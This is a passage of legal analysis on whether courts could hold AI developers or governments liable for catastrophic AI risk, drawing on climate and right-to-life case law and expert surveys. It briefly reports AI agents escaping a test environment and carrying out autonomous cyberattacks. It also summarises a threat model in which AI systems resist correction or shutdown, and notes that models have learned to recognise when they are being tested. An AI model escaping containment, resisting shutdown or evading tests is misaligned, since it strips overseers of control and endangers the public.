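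Regulation would still matter. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a developer that had done so would cite the BMW ruling. The claimant could answer that the Act has no equivalent of the 2035 date. Developers must reduce risk, but the Act doesn't specify when they must stop, which leaves a judge more room to decide what care requires.

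### The UN Guiding Principles

Both Dutch courts also interpreted Shell's standard of care using the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in June 2011. Under these principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. To meet that responsibility, a company should identify the harm it may cause, act to prevent it, check whether its measures work and report on them. Companies should do more the larger they are and the more serious the possible harm is.

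The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights use the word "responsibility" for companies because international human rights law generally imposes its duties on states. The principles also state that they create no new obligations in international law. No court hears complaints under them, so a claimant could not sue a developer merely for ignoring them and would need a legal ground in national law.

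In Shell's case, Dutch courts used the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to interpret the company's duty of care. University of Eastern Finland's *Friends of the Earth Netherlands v Royal Dutch Shell* notes that the District Court considered the principles applicable because the European Commission had expected European businesses to follow them since 2011. The appeal court added that Shell had endorsed them. Google and Meta have made similar public commitments, which a claimant could cite against them.

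A legislature can also make part of this responsibility binding. A 2017 French law requires very large companies to publish and carry out plans to prevent serious harm to human rights and the environment. Campaigners used it against the oil company TotalEnergies, and on 25 June 2026 a Paris court ruled that the company must account for emissions from its customers' use of its oil and gas (Sarliève 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). According to Milieudefensie, the court rejected the company's arguments that it had no influence over those emissions and that an obligation would be ineffective. A claimant could ask whether an AI developer covered by this law had included catastrophic risk in its plan.

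Legislatures can also close this route. In August 2026, New Zealand became the first country to comprehensively rule out civil liability for harm caused by contributing to climate change, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). A government that wanted to attract AI companies could pass a law giving them similar protection.

### Constitutions that bind companies directly

Under section 8 of South Africa's constitution, a right binds a private person or company "if, and to the extent that, it is applicable", given the nature of the right and of the duty it imposes. In *Juma Musjid* (2011), a private trust wanted to evict a public school from its land. The Constitutional Court held that the trust had no duty to provide education but did have a duty not to impair the pupils' right to it. In *Daniels v. Scribante* (2017), the court held that a landowner could not stop a woman living on a farm from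 making basic improvements to her home, and rejected the idea that private parties can never owe positive duties.

The court in *Daniels* asked, among other things, how easily private parties could invade the right and whether exempting them would make it meaningless. Both questions favour someone suing an AI company, because a company that can endanger millions of lives can do as much harm as many states can. The constitution also allows people to sue in the public interest. However, a South African judge must give effect to the right by applying legislation or, where there is none, by applying or developing the common law. The case might therefore end with an argument about reasonable care much like the one in the Netherlands. The main difference is that an ordinary statute could not simply abolish the claimant's constitutional right.

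Kenya's bill of rights binds "all State organs and all persons", and in *Kaushal Kishor* (2023) a majority of India's Supreme Court said the rights to free speech and life can apply against private parties. Neither country hosts a leading frontier developer. Their courts could restrict a service offered locally but would find it hard to stop a training run in the United States.

### Public contracts, subsidies and defence work

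Governments are important customers of AI developers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave several developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, contracts worth up to $200 million each. A claimant might argue that doing such work for a government makes a developer part of the state.

American law makes it difficult to apply constitutional rights to private companies. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private school's decision to dismiss staff was private even though the school received at least 90% of its income from public funds. It compared the school to companies that build ships and submarines for the government. In *Blum v. Yaretsky*, decided the same day, the court said the government is responsible for a private decision only if it coerced or encouraged the company so strongly that the choice was really the government's. Cheap electricity,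 tax relief or a general policy of winning the AI race would not meet that test.

Constitutional rights could bind a private AI developer if the government were closely involved in its work. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Supreme Court treated a private doctor as a state actor because the state owed its prisoners medical care and had hired him to provide it. In *Lebron* (1995), it treated the passenger railway Amtrak as part of the government, which had created the company by statute for public purposes and kept the power to appoint most of its board. By this reasoning, a nationalised AI laboratory would be bound by the Constitution, and a private developer might be if officials directed it to train a particular military model. The claimant would have to challenge that project, since the company would still make its own decisions about its commercial models.

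Britain's Human Rights Act covers private bodies when they perform "functions of a public nature", but work done under a government contract does not always meet that test. In *YL v. Birmingham City Council* (2007), the country's highest court held by three votes to two that a private care home was not performing a public function, even though the council had placed the resident there and was paying for her. Parliament later changed the law for such homes. South African judges went further in the *AllPay* litigation. They held that a company paying social grants for the government owed constitutional duties in that work and could not abandon it when the court found its contract invalid.

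Public funding may therefore help claimants more in a case against the government that provides it than in one against the company. Under the Guiding Principles, states should take extra steps to prevent abuses by companies that receive substantial public support. A government that buys frontier AI can also write safeguards into the contract, so it is harder for that government to argue that it had no practical way to influence the developer.

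## Suing the state for failing to control developers

A claimant can avoid the question of whether rights bind private companies by suing a government under its own duty to protect those rights. The plaintiffs in Irreplaceable Education Fund, the California case of November 2026, did not do this. As of early December 2026, there is no sign in English-language sources of a rights-based suit against a government over frontier AI.

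The nearest case is a petition that asked India's Supreme Court for judicial guidelines on how the central and state governments use AI. The court declined to hear it on 13 August 2026, according to Shrivastava (2026), in *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*. It instead asked the central government to consider the petitioner's suggestions. These included impact assessments, bias audits and human oversight for high-risk systems in areas such as welfare and policing, as Mehta reports in *Supreme Court Asks Centre To Consider Plea Flagging 'High-Risk' AI*. Because the petition concerned the state's own use of AI, the outcome is weak evidence of how a court would treat a claim over private development.

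The fullest legal argument for such a claim comes from three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The right to life obliges a state to protect people, as well as not to kill them arbitrarily.
2. This duty covers dangers from private companies and dangers that no human controls.
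3. Under the precautionary principle, the duty also covers grave dangers that science has not confirmed.
4. AI may cause human extinction, although experts disagree about whether it could.
5. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce that risk.

### The duty to legislate for dangerous activities

The European Court of Human Rights' *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*, which the Dutch Supreme Court later used in *Urgenda*, is the leading authority on private and industrial dangers. A rubbish tip in Istanbul had operated since the early 1970s in breach of technical standards, and people had built homes beside it. In May 1991 experts reported that the tip had no protection against a methane explosion. The city council resisted a recommendation to bring it up to standard and opposed a local mayor's attempt to have a court close it. The methane exploded in April 1993, killing 39 people, including nine members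 of the applicant's family (Quimbee's *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*).

In its 2004 judgment, the court held that a state's primary duty under Article 2 is to create laws and institutions that effectively deter threats to life. For a dangerous activity, the rules must fit its particular features and level of risk. They must cover "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" and compel the people involved to take practical precautions. Turkey had suitable regulations, but the authorities did not apply them. *Asserting the Right to Life*, an article on the case, describes it as the first right-to-life claim over industry to succeed in Strasbourg. It explains that such rulings rest on a state's power to regulate all activities within its jurisdiction, which can make the state indirectly responsible for the harm they cause.

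In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights applied the same duty to a natural disaster. In July 2000 a mudslide killed eight people in Tyrnauz, a town in the Caucasus. A mudslide the year before had damaged the dam that protected the town, and the regional government had since received four warnings. The agency that monitored the mountains asked it to repair the dam, or at least to set up observation posts so that residents could escape in time. The government did neither. Russia argued that the mudslide was an act of God, but the court found a breach. It held that the duty to protect life applies to "any activity, whether public or not" and also requires states to reduce the danger from natural hazards.

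Druzin and colleagues infer that a state would have to protect people from an AI system even after its developer had lost control of it. This is a reasonable reading, since the Strasbourg court has applied the duty to a mudslide, which nobody controlled. The court's cases limit the duty to dangers the state knows about or has reason to know about, and require only reasonable measures. A government might still object that a duty covering every source of danger would make it responsible for almost any death it could have prevented, but these limits answer that objection.

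The professors also argue that every state owes the duty, because the right to life is part of customary international law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined. This claim is less secure. Custom clearly forbids states from killing people arbitrarily, but a government could argue that far less state practice supports a customary duty to supervise private companies.

### How far software development resembles a landfill

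Frontier AI development has several features of a dangerous activity. Companies pursue it deliberately and know much more about its hazards than the public does, and a state can license it. The European Court of Human Rights said in the mudslide case that states deserve more latitude over natural events than over dangerous activities of human origin. It also criticised the Russian courts for expecting victims to prove facts that only the authorities could find out. A claimant in an AI case could cite that criticism when asking a court to order the government to disclose its own risk assessments.

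A state that hosts developers would also struggle to say it had no warning. The White House's 2023 update to its AI research strategy listed "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence among the long-term dangers. According to the complaint in Irreplaceable Education Fund, several developers were reportedly investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar losses of control after the July 2026 escape. Some of the affected systems belonged to public bodies.

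But the risk that AI will kill everyone is very different from the dangers in these two cases. Engineers understood how methane builds up in a landfill, and Turkish regulations already required the drainage system that would have released it. Mudslides hit Tyrnauz regularly in summer, and the court said that a state's duties over natural hazards apply especially to a recurring disaster that affects a distinct inhabited area. An AI catastrophe has never happened, it could affect people anywhere, and no known device would prevent it. Both rulings also came after people had died. Survivors of the mudslide won too, but it had put their lives in obvious danger.

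A claimant can narrow this gap by starting with hazards that have already appeared. Developers know how to isolate a test environment from the internet, monitor what an agent does and shut it down. If a state has seen agents escape repeatedly and still has no binding rules on containment, its position is similar to Istanbul's after the 1991 report. This argument supports a duty to regulate containment much better than it supports a ban on more capable models.

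If an AI incident killed people, the state would also have to investigate the deaths promptly and independently, and be able to punish those responsible. The European Court of Human Rights established this duty for deaths from dangerous activities in the landfill case, and Druzin and colleagues point out that it would apply to an AI attack that fell short of extinction. A claimant could then sue over a poor investigation without proving that anything worse was coming.

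### Whether precaution covers AI

The professors' argument relies heavily on the precautionary principle, because they accept that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity at all. The best-known version of the principle is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, an environmental agreement among governments, and calls for "cost-effective measures".

International courts have given the precautionary principle some legal force. In 2011, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that states sponsoring seabed mining must act on "plausible indications of potential risks". The European Court of Human Rights cited the principle in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), when it found that Romania had not properly assessed the dangers of an industrial site. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, endorsed a precautionary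 approach in its guidance on the right to life.

All these examples concern the environment. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks the precautionary principle applies only to the environment in general international law. They also cite a World Trade Organization panel, which said in 2006 that lawyers were still debating whether it was a general principle of law. The Human Rights Committee tied its endorsement to environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development.

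The professors reply that governments also use precaution in treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. Their best authority is an EU court, which held in *Artegodan* that the precautionary principle covers public health and consumer safety across all EU policy. The argument is therefore stronger against an EU member state than against most other states. It also applies more clearly to a model that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, which is a threat to public health in the ordinary sense, than to a model that takes control from humans, which is further from anything the courts have considered.

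Another objection is that the precautionary principle may permit action without requiring it. The late James Crawford, a judge of the International Court of Justice, wrote that the principle can imply that regulation is "justified" when the evidence is unclear. On this view, a government can use the principle to defend AI restrictions against a trade complaint, but does not break the law by doing nothing. Druzin and colleagues accept that the point is unsettled, although they cite a more demanding view from another judge of the court, Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade.

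This objection is weaker in a rights-based suit than in international law generally. The right to life already requires the state to act, so the claimant needs the precautionary principle only to stop the state from using uncertainty as an excuse. The Dutch Supreme Court used the principle this way in *Urgenda*. A judge would still have to decide how much evidence the principle requires before it applies.

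Druzin and colleagues would like the law to keep AI products off the market until developers understand their potential harm, including any threat to human existence. This would reverse the burden of proof, and they concede that the change lacks sufficient international support. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over factories on a shared river, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof. A claimant suing a state over AI would therefore probably have to produce the evidence.

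Critics also say that precaution ignores what society loses by delaying a useful technology. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain and substantial while its existential risk is speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. The professors respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle who accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Sunstein also wants regulators to use the cheapest effective measures, which would help a claimant who asks for safety testing more than one who asks for a halt.

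### Discretion over the means

Even if a court accepts that a state must act, it may find that the state has done enough. Under the margin of appreciation, a state that omits one measure may meet its duty with another, as the European Court of Human Rights said in the mudslide case. When the judges asked what else Russia had done to protect the town, it could point only to the dam and a mud channel, which it had not maintained. The court concluded that Russia had taken "no measures at all". Turkey lost despite the wide discretion the court allowed it, because its authorities had the power to install a gas-extraction system and could afford one.

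States that have acted to reduce a risk fare better in these suits. Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered rising seas that might make islands uninhabitable in ten to fifteen years. The majority found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia was building sea walls and still had time to do more. It did find that Australia had breached the islanders' rights to their culture and to private and family life.

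Many governments could point to steps they had taken on AI, though few could truthfully say that they had done everything possible. Druzin and colleagues argue that existing laws, including the EU's AI Act, do not directly address the risk of extinction. That is true of the Act's wording, though its preamble mentions problems of control and the risk that AI will make weapons easier to obtain. An EU government would present the Act, with its rules on systemic risk, as its chosen framework. The claimant would then have to show that the framework was inadequate, which is harder than showing that none existed. Druzin and colleagues give limited help with this because they leave the form of regulation to other researchers.

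### Duties for harm abroad

Most frontier developers are in the United States, and most of the others are in China. Someone in Peru or Kenya can bring a climate case over their own country's emissions, but the government with the most control over the danger from AI is a foreign one.

Some international bodies accept that a state can owe duties to people abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in a 2017 advisory opinion that states can be responsible for significant damage to people outside their territory if the activity that caused it began inside that territory or was under their effective control. The Human Rights Committee takes a similar view of activities, including those of companies, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on life in another country. In *Sacchi* (2021), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child accepted that five countries could owe duties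 to children abroad because of their emissions, but it rejected the complaint because the children had not first gone to national courts. An AI catastrophe that began in a Californian data centre would fit the principle well if the claimant could show that it was foreseeable.

But claimants can do little to enforce these duties against the United States or China, the states that matter most. The United States has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. It ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992 but not the protocol that lets individuals bring complaints, and it disputes that its duties extend abroad. It has accepted a procedure that lets other states bring complaints against it, but the Human Rights Committee, which hears them, cannot impose a penalty. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it. Suing either government in another country's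 courts would usually fail because of state immunity, the rule that one state's courts do not judge another state's official acts.

The European Court of Human Rights takes a narrower view of harm abroad. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), six young people in Portugal complained about the emissions of Portugal and 32 other countries. The judges held that the other countries owed the applicants no duties under the Convention because the applicants were outside their jurisdiction. The judges feared that a different ruling would make each state responsible to people almost anywhere in the world.

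Britain is an interesting defendant because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the European Convention on Human Rights binds the British government. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A British resident could try to hold the government to that statement in the British courts and then in Strasbourg, but a French resident would face the *Duarte Agostinho* objection that they are outside Britain's jurisdiction. The government could also argue that DeepMind belongs to an American company, which could move the work elsewhere.

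### What a state without a developer controls

Claimants in most countries would have to ask their own government to protect them from something that happens abroad. Jurisdiction is then no obstacle, because they live in the country they are suing. The difficulty is whether the government can do anything useful. In the mudslide case, the court said that a state's duties depend on where the threat comes from and how far the state can reduce it. A state without a frontier developer may still have several means of influence:

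| Means | What the state could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip equipment | Refuse export licences or attach conditions | Very few states have an essential supplier |
| Data centres | Refuse permits or require operators to report large training runs | Developers can train models elsewhere |
| Market access | Keep unsafe models off the national market | Training can continue abroad |
| Procurement | Buy only from developers with adequate safeguards | One government is a small part of the market |
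| Vote in the EU | Press for stricter common rules | Other members can outvote it |

The AI Act also limits what EU members can do at home. Its preamble says members may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act allows it, and the European Commission, rather than national governments, enforces the rules for the most capable models. A government could therefore argue that EU law forbids what the claimant wants. The Dutch courts, in contrast, could order the State to exceed its EU climate target because the EU treaties let members adopt stricter environmental rules than the common ones. A court could avoid the objection about EU law by ordering ministers to vote for stricter EU rules, but judges are reluctant to direct diplomacy, and one country's vote may not change the outcome.

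For a state without developers, frontier AI is more like the mudslide than the landfill. Russia could not have prevented the mudslide, but it could have warned people and repaired the dam. Such a state could likewise monitor new models, protect its power grid and hospitals against AI-assisted attacks, and make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures protect residents whatever happens abroad, so causation is fairly simple. They would help against a pandemic or a large cyberattack but probably not against an AI capable of causing human extinction.

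### A claim against the Netherlands

The Netherlands has unusual influence over frontier AI for a country without a leading developer. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses them to make most of the processors used to train frontier models. Suppose a Dutch foundation sued to make the State stop licensing exports of these machines until chip buyers accepted binding safety rules.

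The first part of the causal argument is strong. The Dutch State already controls ASML's exports. It has kept the most advanced machines out of China since 2019 and restricted some older ones in 2023 and 2024. EU export law expressly allows a member state to add controls for reasons of public security or human rights. The argument that other suppliers would replace the lost supply, which helped Shell, would be much weaker here because no other company could soon replace ASML. In this respect, the Dutch share of the cause is much larger than in *Urgenda*.

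The causal chain weakens after the machines leave the country, because a chipmaker, a chip designer, a data centre operator and a developer must each make further decisions before anyone trains a dangerous model. The machines already in Taiwan would keep working, and developers already own enormous numbers of chips, so an export ban would slow the growth of computing power over several years but would not stop the next model. Better training methods could also produce more capable systems from the same hardware. ASML could have a faster effect by refusing to service the machines it has sold, but this would also disrupt the supply of chips for phones, cars and hospital equipment. The State could reasonably call that a disproportionate burden.

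A Dutch judge would have no reliable way to tell whether an export ban aimed at particular countries had made the world safer. Stopping sales to China, for example, may reduce the number of developers that can build frontier models, or it may encourage China to build its own machines and leave American companies with less reason to be careful.

Dutch courts have nevertheless reviewed exports because of harm abroad. In February 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal ordered the State to stop sending parts for F-35 fighter jets to Israel, because there was a clear risk that Israel would use them in serious violations of the laws of war. In October 2025 the Supreme Court replaced that decision with an order to reassess the export licence, because the minister had to make that assessment. The claimants could rely on arms-export rules that require a government to refuse a licence when such a risk is clear,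 but no equivalent rule covers catastrophic risk from AI.

In *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway*, the European Court of Human Rights held that before a state allows oil and gas extraction, it must assess the emissions from burning the fuel, including fuel burned abroad, although the court found no breach by Norway. A Dutch claimant could argue by analogy that before the State licenses exports of chip equipment, it must assess how they contribute to catastrophic risk. The claimant would then not have to prove that a ban would prevent a catastrophe, only that the State had approved a significant contribution to a serious danger without assessing it. But even if the claimant won, the State could comply fully with the court's order by carrying out the assessment, and still decide to let the exports continue.

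## Showing that the danger is real and near enough

Any government a claimant sues can argue that the danger from AI is too uncertain or too far in the future. Courts have no common test for harm that has not happened yet. Some require near certainty and others accept a serious possibility, so the same evidence could fail in one court and succeed in another.

### What courts ask about future harm

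American federal courts are among the strictest, and Hunt lost partly because his injury was not "certainly impending". European judges usually start from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). A London schoolteacher had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and in 1988 he wounded the boy and killed his father. The family said the police had missed the warning signs. Global Health Rights' *Osman v. United Kingdom* reproduces the court's test. Authorities breach the right to life if they knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" that a criminal posed to the lives of particular people, and failed to take reasonable steps that might have prevented the harm.

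The Osmans argued that the police could have searched the teacher's home or had him detained under mental health law. They lost because the European Court of Human Rights was not persuaded that the police should have recognised such a risk, or that these steps would have stopped him.

It is less clear how probable the harm must be. Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022) quotes an English appeal judgment that called the *Osman* threshold "a very high degree of risk". The UK Supreme Court was more generous to claimants in *Rabone* (2012), where a hospital had let a suicidal patient go home for two days. Expert evidence put the risk of suicide at about 5% on the day she left, rising to 20% two days later. The judges held that this risk was real because it was substantial and not remote or fanciful. An AI claimant could point out that 5% is also the median expert's estimate for an outcome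 like extinction. But the patient faced that risk within a day, and the hospital could have kept her in.

Courts have adapted the test for dangers that threaten a whole population. The Dutch Supreme Court did so in *Urgenda*, where much of the harm was decades away. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights looked for a serious and genuine threat to life that was "sufficiently ascertainable" and somewhat close in time. Many AI forecasts concern the next few decades, so a claimant could probably show that the threat is close enough. Showing that it is sufficiently ascertainable would be harder, because scientists have no agreed way to measure the risk.

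The UN Human Rights Committee sets a lower threshold in General Comment 36, its guidance on the right to life. States must protect people from "reasonably foreseeable threats" that can cause death, and they can breach the right even if nobody dies. The guidance is not binding, but a claimant can ask a court to follow it. After the incidents of 2026, a government could hardly call a dangerous cyberattack by an AI agent unforeseeable. Experts have also warned of human extinction, but a government would answer that people have often predicted the end of the world. A prediction makes a threat foreseeable only if there are good reasons to believe it.

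The precautionary principle is even more lenient, because it lets a court require action before science has confirmed the danger. But a claimant must still produce some evidence, and the best indication of how much is a German ruling about a particle accelerator.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva reached full power, some people feared that its collisions would create tiny black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres away, asked the German courts to make her government intervene. Germany was one of the twenty member states of CERN, the European physics laboratory that runs the collider, and she wanted it to press for limiting the collider's energy to a level that older machines had already used. She said that in the worst case the planet had less than five years left.

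The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), Germany's constitutional court, refused to take the case, but its account of the law was favourable to people who fear a catastrophe. The greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project might cause apocalyptic harm, experts must be able to rule it out for practical purposes. If scientists are discussing an intelligible way for the harm to happen, or cannot completely exclude one, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state itself takes part in the activity, it must stop doing so.

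The woman lost because she had not shown any such danger. Most physicists who had studied the question thought it impossible. Cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without harm, and dense stars such as white dwarfs would not exist if these black holes could destroy them. Even the few scientists who took the danger seriously claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. The woman added theories, including an "atto-quasar", that nobody had published or worked out. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) translates the court as saying that she could not offer a "coherent account" of how the disaster would happen.

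To meet the court's minimum standards for such a warning, a claimant must address the evidence against it, argue at the level of the science concerned, and describe a chain of events that other people can check. Demanding that the government disprove a fear is not enough, however terrible the outcome would be. Otherwise, the court reasoned, people could stop any research project by inventing a disaster to fit it. Everyone in a technological society has to live with the risks that remain after harm has been ruled out beyond reasonable doubt.

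The court also left it to the government to settle the scientific controversy, provided that officials responsibly considered all tenable findings and had experts assess the risk.

An American suit over the collider failed for similar reasons. Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer from Hawaii, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, filed it in March 2008. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010) reports that the judge found no "credible threat of harm" and noted that the US government did not control the collider.

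Someone suing over AI would be in a much better position than either of these claimants. The warnings come from some of the field's leading researchers, who have published an account of how the harm might happen. In this account, a developer trains a system to pursue goals, the system learns goals the developer did not intend, and it resists correction because being switched off would stop it from achieving them. Researchers can test parts of this account on existing models. There is also no reassuring natural experiment like the cosmic rays, because nothing more intelligent than humans has existed on Earth.

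The German government could say that it had weighed the evidence and that the last steps, from a disobedient model to human extinction, were still hypothetical, but it could not truthfully say that science had ruled the danger out. The judges distinguished the collider from nuclear power, where nobody disputed that radioactive material was deadly and the question was whether engineers could contain it. Frontier AI is somewhere between the two, because models can clearly break into computer systems but nobody has shown that one could take control from humanity.

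### *Lliuya v. RWE*

A climate case decided in 2025 is the clearest example of a court rejecting a claim because the danger was too unlikely. Saúl Luciano Lliuya owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, about 25 kilometres from the glacial lake Palcacocha. In 1941 the lake burst its natural dam, and the flood killed several thousand people. Lliuya argued that global warming was making another flood likely, and sued the German energy company RWE for part of the cost of protecting his home. He first asked for 0.47% of the cost, matching RWE's estimated share of global emissions, and later for 0.38%.

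His claim relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets owners act against interference with their property, including future interference. The Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), a regional appeal court, said that future interference must be probable enough and close enough in time. The court requires less probability when the thing under threat is more important. It set 30 years as the outer limit, partly because nobody could reliably predict the state of the lake beyond that. The judges decided against a shorter period because the house could be destroyed and lives were perhaps in danger.

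To establish the facts, the court's judges and two experts travelled to Peru in May 2022, where the experts surveyed the area around the lake with drones. The experts then simulated ice falling into the water, the wave this would cause and the path of the flood. They had records of four such events in about twenty years, and a fifth followed in January 2024. From these, they used a standard statistical method for extreme events to estimate how often a much larger wave would occur.

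The experts calculated that a flood could reach Lliuya's house only if the wave at the dam was at least 20 metres high. Their written report put the chance of this within 30 years at well under 3%. At the hearing in March 2025, they said such a wave would occur about once in 3,000 years, or about a 1% chance in 30 years. Even if one did, they expected no more than 20 centimetres of slow-moving water at the house, too little to damage its structure.

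Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025) reports that Lliuya's own expert put the chance of a flood wave at 10% or even 20%, because warming was thawing the frozen ground that holds the mountainsides together. The judges preferred the court's experts' estimate of 1%. They added that the risk would be too low even if they multiplied it by two or four, as Lliuya had proposed, to allow for climate change. The Oberlandesgericht Hamm's published summary of the ruling rejects such general multipliers because a court must examine the danger at the particular place.

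Missing data also counted against Lliuya. Nobody had long-term measurements of frozen ground around the lake. The court's experts had planned to drill to check for it, but could not get permission and the cost was too high. Lliuya argued that he did not have to identify a particular trigger because melting glaciers and warming slopes were dangerous by their nature. The judges replied that accepting this argument would mean assuming the frozen ground was there, and they applied the ordinary rule that a claimant who cannot prove a fact loses on it.

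That rule would be a serious obstacle for anyone suing an AI developer under similar law. The judges spent years studying one lake and still would not forecast what would happen to it more than three decades ahead. An estimate of extinction risk depends on future systems that nobody can examine, and the developer holds most of the information about what its models can do.

A suit against a government may face a less demanding test. Lliuya had pointed to German flood law, which requires authorities to map areas where they expect a flood once a century. The court refused to apply this standard because private liability requires a much more definite threat than a public duty to prevent danger does. Lliuya would have failed under the public standard too, because a once-a-century flood has about a 26% chance of happening within 30 years, and the flood he feared was far less likely.

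On other points, the case helps people who want to sue companies. *Haftung für globale Emissionen?* (2025), a briefing by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), notes that the court was the first German higher court to accept that large emitters can be liable for damage abroad. The court also held that RWE's official permits did not oblige Lliuya to put up with serious harm. An AI developer could therefore lose the legal arguments and still win the case, as RWE did, because the harm was not shown to be likely enough.

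### Whether graver harm needs less proof

The German judges in both cases accepted that the graver the harm, the lower the probability a claimant must show. In the collider case they went much further, writing that scientists must practically exclude such a harm, which could require action even at a probability far below 1%. Read literally, that passage would greatly help an AI claimant, because experts have not excluded extinction or something similar if the median expert gives it a 5% chance.

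The passage deserves only limited weight. The court did not need it to reject the complaint, and a three-judge panel's refusal to take a case carries less authority than a full ruling. The judges were also describing a state's constitutional duty to protect life, whereas Lliuya was suing a company over property and had not clearly alleged a danger to life.

Courts do not multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of deaths, though some advocates would go that far. On that reasoning, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is as bad as the certain death of eight million, so even a small risk should be enough. The collider ruling gives a good reason for rejecting this approach, which is that if severity could make up for any lack of evidence, the most extreme prediction would always win. The defendant could also make extreme predictions, for example that delaying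 AI would leave the country defenceless against a rival. The judges therefore let severity lower the threshold only after the claimant had given a coherent account of the danger.

A government's reassurances can be wrong too. Toby Ord and two colleagues argued in 2010, using the collider as an example, that when scientists calculate a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that their calculation is flawed may be much larger. A court could therefore ask how well independent experts have checked the government's assessment, though the judges still would not know the true probability.

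### Scientific assessments

Climate claimants can rely on the IPCC's reports. Scientists write them, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A state that has approved a sentence about the danger of warming cannot easily dispute it in court, and the Dutch State did not try to in *Urgenda*.

The closest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led more than 100 experts in writing it. Over 30 countries nominated people to an advisory panel, but governments did not approve the text line by line. The report says AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control permanently but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also warns that models had become better at recognising when someone was testing them, so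 tests could miss dangerous abilities.

Both sides could quote these findings. A government would cite the statement about existing systems. A claimant would reply that the duty to protect covers foreseeable dangers as well as present ones, and that the report came out five months before AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment. The report gives the court no probability of catastrophe because experts disagree too much about how likely one is.

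The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are to report every year without prescribing policy. Its reports could become the kind of common ground the Dutch judges relied on, especially if governments endorse particular findings. Until then, a state can accept that its members are serious scientists and still dispute their conclusions.

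### Expert surveys

Courts will probably hear a great deal about one large survey, which the research group AI Impacts carried out in late 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked randomly chosen groups of them different versions of a question about extinction:

| What the researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
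|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that this happens because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

A defence lawyer would notice that the second median is higher than the first, even though extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered each question, but the result suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate and that the wording affected their answers. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

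The timescale matters as much as the percentage. If a 5% risk were spread evenly over a century, the chance of catastrophe in the first 30 years would be about 1.5%, close to the probability that the court in *Lliuya* found too low. Researchers who expect very capable AI soon would put much more of the risk in those 30 years, but the survey's median does not establish that timing.

Other forecasters give lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly moved closer. However, both groups had underestimated AI's progress. Superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical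 Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to doubt the groups' low estimates of extinction risk, but it does not show that the higher estimates are right.

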